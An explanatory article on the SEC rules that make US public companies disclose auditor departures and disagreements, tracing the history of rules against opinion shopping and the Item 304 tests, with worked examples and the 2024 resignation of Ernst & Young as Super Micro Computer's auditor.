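# Mandatory disclosure of disagreements between companies and their outside auditors

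## Why a company must explain the loss of its auditor

A company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must have an outside accounting firm, its auditor, examine its financial statements each year. If the auditor resigns or the company dismisses it, the company must report the change to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, within four business days. It reports the change under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, a form for announcing important events. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose, sets the contents of the report, which must state whether the company and auditor disagreed about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter to the SEC confirming or correcting the company's account, and must file the letter publicly.

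Companies may still change auditors at their discretion, as the SEC acknowledged when it published the modern version of the rule in the Federal Register (1988). But they must explain the change because of what an audit is for and who pays for it.

### What the auditor's opinion is worth

A company's managers prepare its financial statements. The auditor checks them by testing samples of transactions, then gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the profession's common standards. *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* (Rietberg, 1988) takes the four possible opinions from a 1984 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* An *unqualified*, or clean, opinion is the most favourable and means that the auditor finds the statements fair without reservation. A *qualified* opinion means that the auditor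 finds them fair except for, or subject to, a stated problem, such as a departure from GAAP or a large uncertainty. An *adverse* opinion means that the auditor finds that they do not fairly present the company's position. In a *disclaimer*, the auditor declines to reach a conclusion, generally because it lacks the necessary information.

Only an unqualified opinion is of much use to a public company, because the SEC's policy is to refuse the others. *Statement of John S. R. Shad* (Shad, 1985), the SEC chairman's testimony to a House subcommittee, explains the reasoning, which dates from 1938. The agency presumes that financial statements are misleading if they rest on accounting principles without "substantial authoritative support", even if the auditor's report or a footnote discloses the problem. So an auditor who objects to a company's accounting cannot settle the matter by writing the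 objection into its opinion and letting investors decide. Either the company changes the figures, the auditor gives way, or the company finds another auditor.

The SEC's refusal to accept qualified opinions was never quite total. Auditors in the 1980s also qualified their opinions over uncertainties, which probably explains why a fair number of public companies had qualified opinions on file. An auditor who has substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for the coming year issues a going-concern opinion. The SEC accepts this kind of opinion because the accounting is not in dispute, but no management wants one.

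### Paid by the company it judges

In *Arthur Young* the Supreme Court called the auditor a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public. Yet the company selects and pays the auditor, and can dismiss it at any time for almost any reason or none. Managers often hold shares or stock options, and a qualified opinion tends to lower the share price, so Rietberg sees a personal motive, as well as a corporate one, for avoiding such an opinion. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, now appoints and oversees the auditor of a company listed on a stock exchange, though the company still pays the fee.

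Competition weakened the auditor's position in the 1980s. Discounts of 30% to 50% were common, and one New York venture-capital company that had been paying $40,000 to $45,000 for its audit accepted a bid of $12,500. Critics suspected the large firms of selling audits cheaply to win consulting work from the same clients. Between 1982 and 1984 the eight largest firms' accounting and auditing revenue grew 14%, while their management consulting revenue grew 33%. The consulting fees at stake with any one client may have been smaller than this growth suggests. Shad testified that all but one of the eleven firms with more than 100 SEC-registered clients earned well under 10% of their fees from those clients by consulting, and that SEC staff had found no evidence in 1981 of consulting work compromising an audit.

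A company can benefit from this arrangement without dismissing its auditor. An auditor who knows that a rival would sign off on the accounts may do so too, even if the company never threatens to switch. Rietberg thought this was the larger problem, and counts of auditor changes can't measure it.

### What counts as opinion shopping

The SEC defined opinion shopping in July 1985. Under that definition, a company and its new auditor may have taken part in opinion shopping when the company changes auditors to get one willing to interpret GAAP in a way that "frustrates the reporting of the true economic substance of transactions or events". The definition therefore requires a change of auditor, a motive for the change, and a harmful effect on the accounts. By 1988 the SEC was describing opinion shopping more loosely, as the search for an auditor who will support such an accounting treatment,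 which includes approaches a company makes before it dismisses its current auditor.

Rietberg distinguishes replacing an auditor over a disagreement from auditor shopping, the ordinary search for a cheaper or more competent firm. The two look alike from outside because a company that has just lost an argument with its auditor can truthfully announce that the new firm charges less.

A hypothetical case that Rietberg adapts from an accounting journal illustrates the kind of dispute involved. A manufacturer's research department has developed a promising technology, but the company will have to spend heavily for several years before any money comes back, which will hurt its reported results. Its finance staff propose a new subsidiary that would sell stock to outside investors and borrow from the manufacturer to fund the research. In return, the manufacturer would get notes that it could convert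 into the subsidiary's stock at any time, and a dominant position on the subsidiary's board.

Suppose the parent lends the subsidiary $10 million in a year and the subsidiary spends all of it on research. If the parent consolidates the subsidiary, combining their accounts as though the two were one company, the loan between them cancels out and the group reports $10 million of research expense. If the parent leaves the subsidiary out, the parent's statements show the same $10 million as an asset, a loan owed to it, and no research expense.

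The company's auditor insists on consolidation, arguing that the arrangement puts form over substance. The parent funds the work, dominates the board and can take up the stock if the research succeeds. If the research fails, the notes are probably worth little, but that loss will appear years later. The company then consults a second accounting firm, which is willing to keep the accounts separate. The current auditor refuses to change its position and warns that it will qualify its opinion. Since neither the investors nor the SEC would accept a qualified opinion, the company replaces its auditor with the second firm and gets the accounting it wanted.

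Accountants had a reasonable reply to complaints about such cases. Accounting takes judgement, so two honest professionals can read the same transaction differently, and nobody blames a patient for seeking a second medical opinion. Rietberg answers that the patient wants to learn the truth, whereas the opinion shopper already knows the answer it wants. A diagnosis also matters mainly to the patient, while investors and creditors rely on an audit opinion that the company chose. This second point is stronger because it holds even if the company sincerely believes in its own accounting. It also suggests why the SEC relied on disclosure. Regulators can rarely prove a motive, but they can require a company to report that its auditor objected and let investors draw their own conclusions.

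### What officials believed in 1985

In *The Accounting Profession*, a speech to accountants in May, SEC commissioner Peters (1985) said the agency thought opinion shopping was increasing and had made it an enforcement priority. The SEC had received 678 reports of auditor changes in fiscal 1984. Few such reports had historically mentioned an accounting disagreement, though Peters thought this was changing. Her counsel gave another count in December. According to Powers (1985), in *Enforcement and the In-House Professional*, 523 public companies changed auditors in 1984, 9% more than in 1983 and 75% more than in 1981. The totals probably differ because the first is a count of filings in a fiscal year and the second is a count of companies. Rietberg traces the second count to a trade newsletter, *Public Accounting Report*.

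Neither number is strong evidence about opinion shopping. Powers conceded that competition among accounting firms explained the great majority of changes, and the newsletter's interviews with companies that had switched support this: 32% gave lower cost as a reason, 29% better service and 19% the need for a larger firm. Corporate mergers accounted for a fifth of the changes in 1984, up from 13% in 1982. Although 19% of the companies that switched had recently received a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, none gave that as its reason for leaving. A separate study found that 14% of auditor changes followed a disagreement. That figure excludes unreported disagreements and does not show that the reported ones caused the changes.

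Two cases seem to have moved the officials to act. In the first, Broadview Financial Corporation, a savings-and-loan holding company, sold undeveloped land, lent the buyer the money to buy it, and recorded as revenue a $4 million fee that came out of the loan, in effect paying itself. When its auditors learned where the money came from, they indicated that Broadview should restate its accounts. Broadview instead took the question to four other large accounting firms and ended up with one that would accept its treatment. It later restated its results in a settlement with the SEC, without admitting guilt. In the second case, *Wade*, two savings and loans dismissed their auditors after a dispute over mortgage-backed securities and hired accountants who let them push losses into future years. The new accountants never asked their predecessors about the dispute. The SEC barred two of them for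 three years from work involving companies that file with it, and imposed a broader ban on a third.

Two cases cannot show how common a practice is, but Peters argued that even one was too many because of its effect on the credibility of financial reporting.

### How the rule grew

The rule that these officials wanted to strengthen had taken shape in December 1974, in Accounting Series Release 165. Until then, a company had to file a Form 8-K only when it hired a new auditor, so it could lose its auditor and not report the loss until it had found a replacement. The 1974 release required a company to file when its auditor resigned or was dismissed. The SEC also said that it wanted companies to report every disagreement, including those settled to the auditor's satisfaction, presumably because a company might give way to its auditor and still dismiss it later.

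In an internal memo two months earlier, *Disclosure of Auditor-Client Relationships*, Seamons (1974) told a commissioner that "Sandy", evidently the SEC's chief accountant John C. Burton, wanted to give auditors more leverage over management and make disagreements public. The staff who handled corporate filings doubted that a disclosure agency should be reshaping the relationship between auditor and client, and Burton readily admitted that most of the proposals concerned substance rather than disclosure. One proposal would have required a company that switched auditors after a disagreement to show, in a footnote, how later transactions of the same kind would have looked under the former auditor's method. The company would then gain little by switching, and Burton expected the requirement to work mainly as a deterrent. A version of it survives in Item 304(b).

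In 1976 the SEC relaxed part of the requirement, so that companies had to report a disagreement again only if the new auditor had accepted what the old one rejected. Compliance was poor, and by 1978 the SEC was complaining that the reports had seriously deteriorated. Some companies had reported no disagreements even though the former auditor's letter, in the same file, described one.

The SEC's July 1985 request for comment dealt with two gaps. Companies and auditors were reading "disagreement" narrowly, and a company could seek other firms' views without investors learning of it. The SEC suggested three remedies. The mildest would have required a company that changed auditors to disclose if it had sought other firms' opinions on specific accounting issues or had hired a firm whose view differed from its predecessor's. A stricter version would have covered every request for another accountant's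 opinion, even if the company kept its auditor. The third would have required companies to name any accountants they consulted before changing an accounting principle. The response was overwhelmingly negative, and most commenters thought self-regulation was sufficient. Within a year or so, though, the profession had adopted its own standard for firms that give accounting advice to another firm's client.

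In April 1988 the SEC took the mildest course. Its amendments clarified that "disagreement" has a broad meaning, which depends on whether the auditor would have mentioned the matter in its report if it had stayed unresolved. They also added four "reportable events", which are warnings from the auditor that a company must disclose even if it never disputed them. Without these, a company would have no disagreement to disclose if its auditor raised a serious concern and left before management replied. Companies also had to describe certain consultations with the new auditor during roughly the two years before they hired it. The SEC dropped a proposal to make them name the other firms they had consulted, partly because commenters doubted its relevance. So a company that consulted several accounting firms, as Broadview had, would have to describe the views of only the one it hired.

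Rietberg, writing that autumn, called the amendments more of the existing remedy. He thought the problem was that companies chose and paid their own auditors, which the amendments did not change. He preferred a new system of inquiry centres under the SEC.

A company had 15 days to report that its auditor had left, and many investors could buy shares in that time without knowing. On the day it announced the amendments, the SEC (1988) also invited comments on a shorter deadline. Ruder (1988), the SEC's chairman, explained in *Concerning the Report of the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting* that the proposal would cut the period to five calendar days, so that investors would learn of a former auditor's concerns sooner. Congressman Ron Wyden had pointed out to him that the company files the auditor's letter, and that a company committing fraud has every reason to withhold it,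 whatever the deadline. Ruder doubted that the SEC had the power to make auditors file directly. Coulson (1988), in *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants*, reported to him that the SEC had asked the accountants' professional body to consider requiring departing auditors to alert the SEC when the company's report or the auditor's letter did not arrive on time.

In 1989, the SEC settled on a deadline of five business days for reporting auditor changes. Most other events on Form 8-K kept the 15-day limit until 2004, when the SEC followed an instruction in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to speed up disclosure and set a deadline of four business days for nearly all events, including auditor changes.

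## Deciding whether a disagreement or warning must be reported

After an auditor leaves, the company must decide whether anything that passed between them over the previous two or three years belongs in its report. The rule is Item 304, in the SEC's *Subpart 229.300*. Its wording comes from the 1988 amendments, and the SEC has not changed it since March 1989. Paragraph (a)(1)(iv) contains the test for a disagreement. Paragraph (a)(1)(v) lists the reportable events, four kinds of warning that the company must report even if there was no dispute. Instructions 4 and 5, printed after the rule, settle many of the doubtful cases.

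### The test for a disagreement

Item 304 applies only after an auditor departs, so a company that disagrees with its auditor but keeps it has nothing to report under that item. A departure occurs when the auditor resigns, the company dismisses it, or the auditor declines to stand for re-election after finishing the current audit. The departure of a significant subsidiary's auditor also counts if the main auditor's report expressed reliance on that firm's work.

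The disagreement must also fall within a look-back period, which covers the company's two most recent fiscal years and the "subsequent interim period" before the auditor's departure. In published answers, the SEC staff (2011) explained that the interim period runs to the day the auditor leaves, so a company can't stop counting at the end of its last quarter. A company that describes the change again in a later document still counts back from the departure, according to an earlier staff answer (SEC, 2008).

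The look-back period therefore varies in length. If a company's fiscal year is the calendar year and its auditor leaves on December 20, 2026, the company must search 2024, 2025 and nearly all of 2026. If the auditor leaves on January 5, 2027, the search covers 2025, 2026 and the first five days of 2027. Waiting about two weeks therefore removes 2024 from the search.

Disputes over year-end accounts usually come up early in the following year, which can make it unclear whether they must be reported. Under the rule's wording, a company that loses its auditor in 2026 must report a February 2024 argument about its 2023 accounts, because the argument took place in 2024. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a staff handbook, summarises the requirement as covering disagreements "in connection with audits of the two most recent years", which could be read as excluding that argument. The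 rule takes precedence over the handbook, so reporting the argument is safer.

The disagreement has to concern accounting principles or practices, disclosure in the financial statements, or the scope or procedure of the audit. The rule does not cover a dispute about fees, but it does cover a dispute about whether the auditor may write to a customer to confirm a debt, because confirming debts is an audit procedure.

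Within those subjects, Instruction 4 requires companies to read the word "disagreements" broadly. A disagreement does not require an argument, "merely a difference of opinion". Suppose the finance chief proposes an accounting treatment, the auditor rejects it, and the finance chief drops the idea in the same conversation. Nobody has argued, but investors would learn from the exchange that management wanted accounting its auditor would not accept, much as they would from a long dispute. If only arguments counted, a company could avoid disclosure by conceding quickly.

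A difference of opinion counts as a disagreement only if it arises at what the rule calls the decision-making level, between the people responsible for presenting the company's financial statements and those responsible for the auditor's report. A junior auditor's dispute with a bookkeeper over an invoice doesn't qualify, but there may be a disagreement if the engagement partner, who leads the audit, raises the same point with the finance chief and they differ.

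Under Instruction 5, an oral statement is generally enough if it comes from the partner, another person responsible for the firm's opinion, or someone they have chosen to speak for them. Auditors often raise problems by telephone before anyone drafts a memo, and without this instruction a company could avoid disclosure by asking the auditor not to write anything down.

Even then, the difference counts only if it was serious enough that the auditor would have referred to it in connection with its audit report had the two sides never settled it. The company has to make that judgment. The test is odd because the company could hardly ever have used an audit report with such a reference. Under the SEC manual, an annual report containing that kind of audit report generally counts as late, and the company can then lose the use of a simpler form for selling new securities.

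### Why settled disagreements count

Item 304 expressly covers disagreements resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. Companies may find this the least natural part of the test, but the SEC's refusal of qualified opinions also explains it. A company needs an unqualified opinion, so it normally has to settle every serious dispute before it can file its annual report. If settled disputes were exempt, the rule would cover only those still open when the auditor left.

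So a clean opinion is not evidence that there was no disagreement, and a company that infers agreement from the auditor's signature misapplies the test.

A rule this broad could, however, cover routine differences that arise in an audit. Auditors form first impressions from incomplete files, and many of their objections are resolved when a missing document, such as a contract, is found. Instruction 4 therefore excludes initial differences of opinion based on incomplete facts or preliminary information. The exclusion applies only if further facts resolved the matter to the auditor's satisfaction and the company and auditor no longer disagreed once they both had those facts.

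The exception covers an auditor that changes its mind because it has learned something new about the transaction. It does not seem to cover an auditor that had all the facts from the start and changed its mind after the company argued for its own reading of an accounting standard. The two sides then held different opinions on the same facts, which is still a disagreement even though the company won the argument.

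For each disagreement that passes the test, the company must describe it and say whether the board or its audit committee discussed the subject with the auditor. It must also say whether it has authorised the former auditor to answer the next auditor's questions fully, and explain any limit it has set.

### Warnings that count without a dispute

The four reportable events cover warnings that the company accepted or left unanswered. The company must give the same information for each event as for a disagreement. If a warning led to a difference of opinion, the company reports it once, as a disagreement.

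Event A is a warning that the company lacks the internal controls it needs to produce reliable financial statements. Internal controls are routines that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as reconciling bank balances or requiring two people to approve a payment.

In event B, the auditor tells the company that, because of something it has learned, it can no longer rely on what managers say or is unwilling to be associated with the financial statements they have prepared. An audit depends heavily on managers' answers to questions that documents can't settle, so an auditor who no longer believes those answers loses much of its evidence.

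Event C covers unfinished inquiries. The auditor tells the company that it needs to expand its audit significantly, or that it has found information that, if investigated further, might undermine past or future accounts or the auditor's trust in management. The event is reportable if the auditor then does not do the extra work for any reason, including its departure.

Event D involves a firmer finding. The auditor has told the company about information that, in its judgement, materially affects the fairness or reliability of past or future accounts, or of an earlier audit report, and they have not resolved the issue to the auditor's satisfaction by the time the auditor leaves.

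Events C and D are not reportable if the auditor finishes the inquiry or accepts the correction before leaving. Events A and B are still reportable, because they require only the warning. All four also require the auditor to have "advised" the company, so a suspicion the auditor keeps to itself is not reportable, however well founded. A telephone call from the partner is generally enough to meet this requirement.

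Event A has given companies the most trouble, partly because its wording is older than the terms auditors now use for control problems. A *material weakness* is one or more flaws in controls that leave a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going uncaught. In their answers, the SEC staff treat being told of a material weakness as equivalent to being told that the necessary controls do not exist, so it is always event A. A *significant deficiency*, a less serious flaw, is not event A by itself. It may still lead to event C if the auditor decides the flaw requires it to expand its work significantly but does not do so.

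Fixing a material weakness does not remove the duty to disclose the auditor's warning about it. If an auditor reported a weakness in 2024 and the company fixed it by the middle of 2025, the company must still disclose the warning if the auditor leaves in 2026. It can describe the repair in the same filing. This rule is consistent with the treatment of settled disagreements.

### A December sale, with three endings

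Suppose a company expects pre-tax income of $20 million for 2025, including $3 million of profit on a sale it booked in late December. On February 10, 2026, the audit engagement partner calls the finance chief and says the sale belongs in 2026. The finance chief thinks it belongs in 2025.

Most of the test is already met. The timing of a sale is a question of accounting principle, both people are at the decision-making level, and the call counts even without a letter. The sale makes up 15% of the year's profit, so the auditor could hardly have given an unqualified opinion while believing the sale was recorded in the wrong year. Whether the company has to report the difference of opinion depends on what happens next.

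In the first ending, the partner objected because the file contained no proof that the goods had reached the customer by December 31. The finance chief finds the carrier's receipt, signed on December 30, and the partner accepts the sale. The exception for incomplete facts applies, so if the auditor leaves in August, the company does not have to report a disagreement over this sale. It should still check what else the partner said. If she told the company that its habit of losing delivery papers was a material weakness, it still has to report event A.

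The exception would also not apply if the receipt settled only part of the matter. For example, the partner might have seen the receipt and still objected because the customer could return the goods until April, then given way only after the finance chief argued that returns were unlikely. Although the receipt was a new fact, the two would still have had a difference of opinion about returns.

In the second ending, both sides know about the right of return from the beginning but draw different conclusions from it. The company gives way, moves the sale into 2026 and reports $17 million. The auditor issues an unqualified opinion. The company has nothing to report under Item 304 yet, because the auditor is still there. In September it changes auditors to save money. It must now disclose the February disagreement, even though it gave way, corrected the accounts and changed auditors for an unrelated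 reason. Had it kept the auditor longer, the disagreement would have stayed within the look-back period for any departure up to the end of 2028, but not for one on January 2, 2029.

In the third ending, the company dismisses the auditor on February 20, in the middle of the audit. It might be tempted to say that the auditor never issued a report on 2025, so nobody can know what the report would have contained. But the test is hypothetical by design, and it applies to a report that the auditor never wrote as easily as to one that it did. Nor can the company rely on the exception for incomplete facts. Even if the carrier's receipt was in a drawer all along and would have satisfied the partner, she never saw it, so no new fact resolved the difference. What the company must report depends on how far matters had gone by the day of the dismissal:

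| Position on February 20 | What the company must report |
|---|---|
| The partner had said that the sale belonged in 2026, and the finance chief had disagreed | A disagreement |
| The partner had told the company of her conclusion that the sale was in the wrong year, and nobody had replied | Event D |
| The partner had said that her firm needed to expand the audit significantly to examine other December sales, and it had not yet done so | Event C |
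| The partner had doubts but had not mentioned them to the company | Nothing |

The second row is the kind of case for which the SEC added the reportable events in 1988.

### Where companies misjudge the test

Under Item 304, a disagreement can be reportable even if it did not cause the auditor's departure. The company must say whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed, and whether the board or its audit committee recommended or approved the decision to change auditors, but it does not have to give a reason for the change. A company that volunteers a reason, such as lower fees, must still disclose any reportable disagreement.

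The SEC staff's published answers probably address other mistakes companies made, since agencies tend to publish answers to questions that keep coming up. One answer covers going-concern opinions. A separate paragraph of Item 304 requires a company to disclose any modification of the auditor's report for uncertainty in the past two years, and the staff count a going-concern paragraph as one. A company that overlooked this requirement might leave out an auditor's doubt about its survival, reasoning that the doubt was neither a disagreement nor one of the four events.

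Many larger companies receive a separate audit opinion on their internal controls. An adverse opinion on controls does not fall under that paragraph, which covers only reports on the financial statements, but it is also a warning of a material weakness and therefore counts as event A.

If there were no disagreements, the company must say so, but it doesn't have to say that there were no reportable events. When a filing doesn't mention reportable events, investors can't tell whether the company looked for them and found none or overlooked the requirement. The former auditor's letter gives some protection against such an oversight.

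### The SEC's proposals of 2026

The SEC spent much of 2026 proposing to reduce what companies must disclose, but none of its main proposals appears to be aimed at the tests in Item 304. The broadest effort began in January, when the SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, asked for comments on the rest of Regulation S-K after an earlier request about executive pay. Item 304 is therefore open to review, but there seems to be little demand for changing it, at least among the lawyers who advise companies. A committee of the American Bar Association (2026) replied in May with recommendations on about two dozen items, but Item 304 was not among them.

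Later proposals would change related disclosure rules but not Item 304's tests. In September the SEC (2026) proposed ending the requirement that companies deliver an annual report to shareholders. This might require a matching edit to Instruction 2 to Item 304, which refers to that report as one place where an auditor who thinks the company's account is wrong may publish a short statement of its own. In November the SEC (2026) proposed changes to disclosure about executive and director pay.

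The May proposal on audits of internal controls is the one most likely to affect what companies report about departing auditors. All but the newest public companies must publish their managers' assessment of their controls each year. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires larger companies to have their auditor examine the controls and give an opinion. This requirement generally applies once outside investors' shares are worth $75 million, but many recently listed companies and those with low revenue are exempt.

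The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would limit the requirement to companies with at least $2 billion of shares held by outside investors. According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings* (2026), a company would have to stay above that level for two consecutive years and have at least five years of public reporting, so even a very large company would be exempt for its first five years on the market. About a quarter of all reporting companies would no longer have their controls audited. According to King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026), about 81% of public companies would qualify for the lighter rules, leaving roughly a fifth subject to the requirement.

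The SEC argues that audits of controls are expensive, especially relative to a small company's size, and that the burdens of being public help keep companies private. The number of companies filing on its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. The SEC concedes that an audit of controls may reveal a material weakness that managers had missed or had described as less serious.

That concession matters for Item 304 because event A depends on a warning from the auditor, and fewer auditors would be looking for the problem. Event A itself would remain in force for every company, since Deloitte's list of the disclosures that the proposal would scale back does not include Item 304. An auditor hired to give an opinion on controls has to test them and, if it finds a material weakness, must normally issue an adverse opinion. An auditor hired only to check the financial statements studies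 controls to plan its other work, which, according to the SEC manual, may be too little to support an opinion on whether the controls are effective. It will still find some weaknesses, for instance when it discovers a large error that the company's own checks should have caught.

If the invented company's outside shares were worth $300 million and it had no other exemption, the proposal would end its audit of controls. Its auditor might still insist on moving the $3 million sale into 2026, and that disagreement would be as reportable as before. But the auditor would have less reason to test how the company records sales at the end of every quarter, so it would be less likely to find a reportable weakness.

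Managers would still have to assess the controls and disclose any material weakness in the annual report. But if they found the weakness themselves and the auditor never advised them of it, the situation would not meet the wording of event A, and the company could leave the weakness out of its report on the auditor's departure. Reported control warnings could therefore fall without any improvement in controls, though nobody can yet say by how much. The comment period closed in July. As of September, the SEC had not issued final rules but would probably do so promptly, according to *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Cahill.

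## Filing the report and obtaining the former auditor's answer

Once its auditor leaves, a company has four business days to search two or three years of dealings with the auditor, apply these tests to decide what it must report, and publish its account.

### The deadlines

The four days normally start on the first business day after the event, according to *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2023), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale. If the auditor leaves on a weekend or holiday, the SEC's instructions to the form count the next business day as the first. If an auditor resigns on a Friday, Saturday or Sunday, the deadline is therefore the following Thursday, unless a holiday intervenes.

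According to the SEC's staff answers (2008), a company must report a change of auditor on Form 8-K, even if it is about to publish its annual report and could mention the change there. It must make any amendment on the same form. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a law firm's checklist, also warns against vague phrases such as "parted ways", which hide who ended the relationship.

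Hiring the next auditor is a separate event with its own four-day deadline. If the departure and the hiring fall close together, one form can cover both. Some companies announce a dismissal while the auditor is still finishing the year's work. The first report is then due before the look-back period has ended, so Cooley advises the company to say that it will file an amendment, and to update its answers when the audit is complete.

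A company that reports an auditor change late can lose the use of the SEC's short form for selling new securities, because the SEC's exceptions for some late Forms 8-K don't cover these reports. A false or missing statement about a disagreement is more serious, because it breaches the company's duty under Section 13(a) of the Securities Exchange Act to file accurate reports. The SEC can seek a fine for that breach without proving that the company meant to mislead anyone.

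The company must give the former auditor a copy of its disclosure no later than the day of filing. Item 304 does not entitle the auditor to see a draft, so it may first read the company's account on the same day investors do. The company must also ask the auditor for a letter, addressed to the SEC, stating whether it agrees with that account and, if not, where it disagrees.

If the former auditor's letter is ready in time, the company files it with the report. If not, the company must ask for the letter promptly enough to file it within ten business days of the report, and must file it within two business days of receiving it. A letter that arrives on the third business day is therefore due on the fifth, so the company cannot hold back an unfavorable letter until the tenth.

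Ten business days is a long time for investors to trade on one side's account, but an accounting firm may want its lawyers to review its letter closely before it contradicts a former client. Item 304 therefore allows an interim letter that identifies specific areas of concern and says a fuller letter will follow within the ten days. The company must file the interim letter within two business days too, so an auditor that thinks the report is badly wrong can warn investors within a few days.

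The auditor can also decline to write a letter. Item 304 places its duties on the company, which must ask for the letter but can't compel the auditor to provide it. If the auditor refuses, the SEC staff says the company should disclose the refusal in its Form 8-K. Cooley adds that the company can do so in an amendment if it has already filed the first report. Investors then know that the auditor hasn't confirmed the company's account, but not why. A refusal might reflect a quarrel over fees, fear of a lawsuit or a serious objection that the auditor does not want to put in writing.

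Companies must also repeat the disclosure in the proxy statement, the document they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. According to Cooley's checklist, they must do so for at least two years. Unlike with the initial report, the company must show the former auditor its text before filing, though this may be months after the news first came out. If the auditor finds the text wrong or incomplete, it has ten business days to submit a statement, normally of no more than 200 words, for the company to print.

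### Super Micro loses its auditor

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers for AI and other uses, used almost all the time the rule allows. It had reported its previous change of auditor, to Ernst & Young (EY), in March 2023 (Super Micro Computer, 2023). EY's first audit was to cover the fiscal year that ended in June 2024. EY resigned during that audit, on Thursday, October 24, 2024, so it never gave an opinion on any of the company's annual accounts.

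| Step | Limit | Last day for Super Micro |
|---|---|---|
| Company files Form 8-K | Four business days after the resignation | Wednesday, October 30 |
| EY receives a copy | The day of filing | Wednesday, October 30 |
| Company files EY's letter | Ten business days after the report, or two after receiving the letter if that is sooner | Thursday, November 14 |

The last date allows for Veterans Day, November 11, when the SEC is closed. The company filed its report on October 30, the deadline. EY's answer was also public that day, so the ten-day limit did not apply.

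Three months earlier, in late July, EY had told the audit committee of Super Micro Computer's board that it was concerned about governance, transparency and internal control over financial reporting, according to the explanatory note in the company's late quarterly report (*Form 10-Q*) for the period to September 2024. The board set up a special committee to investigate and announced this on August 30. Super Micro also delayed its annual report. In the meantime the short seller Hindenburg Research, which profits when a share price falls, had accused the company of accounting manipulation. But Item 4.01 did not require Super Micro to publish EY's concerns while EY remained its auditor.

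EY's resignation letter, which the company described in its October report, was unusually blunt. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*, a trade blog post, quotes EY as saying that it was resigning because of information that had recently come to its attention. EY said it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it and was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". It had also concluded that it could not continue the audit in accordance with the law or its professional obligations.

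Most of this follows the wording of event B, the reportable event that covers an auditor's loss of trust in management, so closely that EY's lawyers surely worked from Item 304. But event B does not mention the audit committee. That committee is supposed to protect the auditor from pressure by managers, so if the auditor can't believe the committee either, it has nobody left inside the company to appeal to. EY also questioned whether the board could act independently of the chief executive, Charles Liang, and whether the company was committed to "integrity and ethical values", a basic principle of the framework that companies use to judge their controls.

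Super Micro said it disagreed with EY's decision to resign because many audit procedures were incomplete and the special committee had not finished its work. Wallstreetcn's *Super Micro Computer plummets 34% as Ernst & Young resigns as auditor* (2024), a news report from the same day, adds that the company did not expect EY's concerns to lead to any restatement of its results for fiscal 2024 or earlier. A dispute about whether EY should have resigned is not a disagreement under Item 304. The company stated that there had been no Item 304 disagreements or reportable events "other than what's described" in the October report. Readers had to compare EY's words with the SEC's list to work out which category applied.

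The company's statement also contains a small qualification that Item 304 does not. It denies any other disagreement that "to our knowledge" EY would have mentioned in an audit report. The phrase is reasonable because the test depends on what the auditor would have done, which the company can only guess. The auditor's letter is needed for the same reason.

EY's letter to the SEC, a separate document from its resignation letter, did not settle the argument. Wallstreetcn reported that EY agreed with only certain parts of the company's account. An investor posting as Money Thrill on the forum of the trading app Moomoo quoted the letter as agreeing with the first eight paragraphs and saying that EY had no basis to agree or disagree with the rest. If the quotation is accurate, taking no position on the rest was not a strong rebuke, because an auditor that has left cannot know whether the company's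 forecast about restatements will prove right, and Item 304 does not require it to find out. But this also means that a former auditor's letter can leave the most reassuring sentences in a company's report unconfirmed without contradicting them.

Super Micro's shares fell 33% on October 30, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. By the end of that week they were down 45%, erasing their gains for 2024. Average market reactions to auditor changes are much smaller. Investors were reacting to more than the auditor's opinion of the managers. The resignation also meant a longer delay to the annual report and a risk that Nasdaq would delist the shares, and the company was already reported to be under federal investigation. On November 1 the company disclosed that a lender had given it more time to deliver audited accounts, in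 return for a promise to keep at least $150 million in unrestricted cash.

NBC New York's *Super Micro shares plunge 33% as auditor resigns after raising concerns* reports that the company paid the SEC a $17.5 million penalty in 2020. The SEC said Super Micro had recorded revenue too early. The case did not concern the company's statements about its auditors.

### Whether EY was right

Super Micro's special committee published its conclusions on December 2, 2024. According to Super Micro Computer's *Form 8-K* (2024), the evidence raised no substantial concerns about the integrity of senior management or the audit committee, and the facts did not support EY's resignation or the conclusions in its letter. Investors now had contradictory accounts from the company and its former auditor, and only the company was still adding to its account. Item 304 lets a former auditor respond once, to the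 company's report of the change, and has no procedure for responding to findings published five weeks later.

Lawyers from Cooley, the firm that also wrote the checklist, spent more than 9,000 hours on the investigation, and forensic accountants spent another 2,500. They interviewed 68 people and collected over 9 million documents. The committee examined 52 sales, including two that EY had picked out, and did not disagree with how the company had recorded any of them. It found no pattern of shipping unfinished products at the end of a quarter to bring revenue forward.

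There is reason for caution about the verdict because the committee had only one member, and the board whose independence EY doubted had chosen her. Susie Giordano, a lawyer, was appointed as a director that August to lead the review and had no part in the earlier events.

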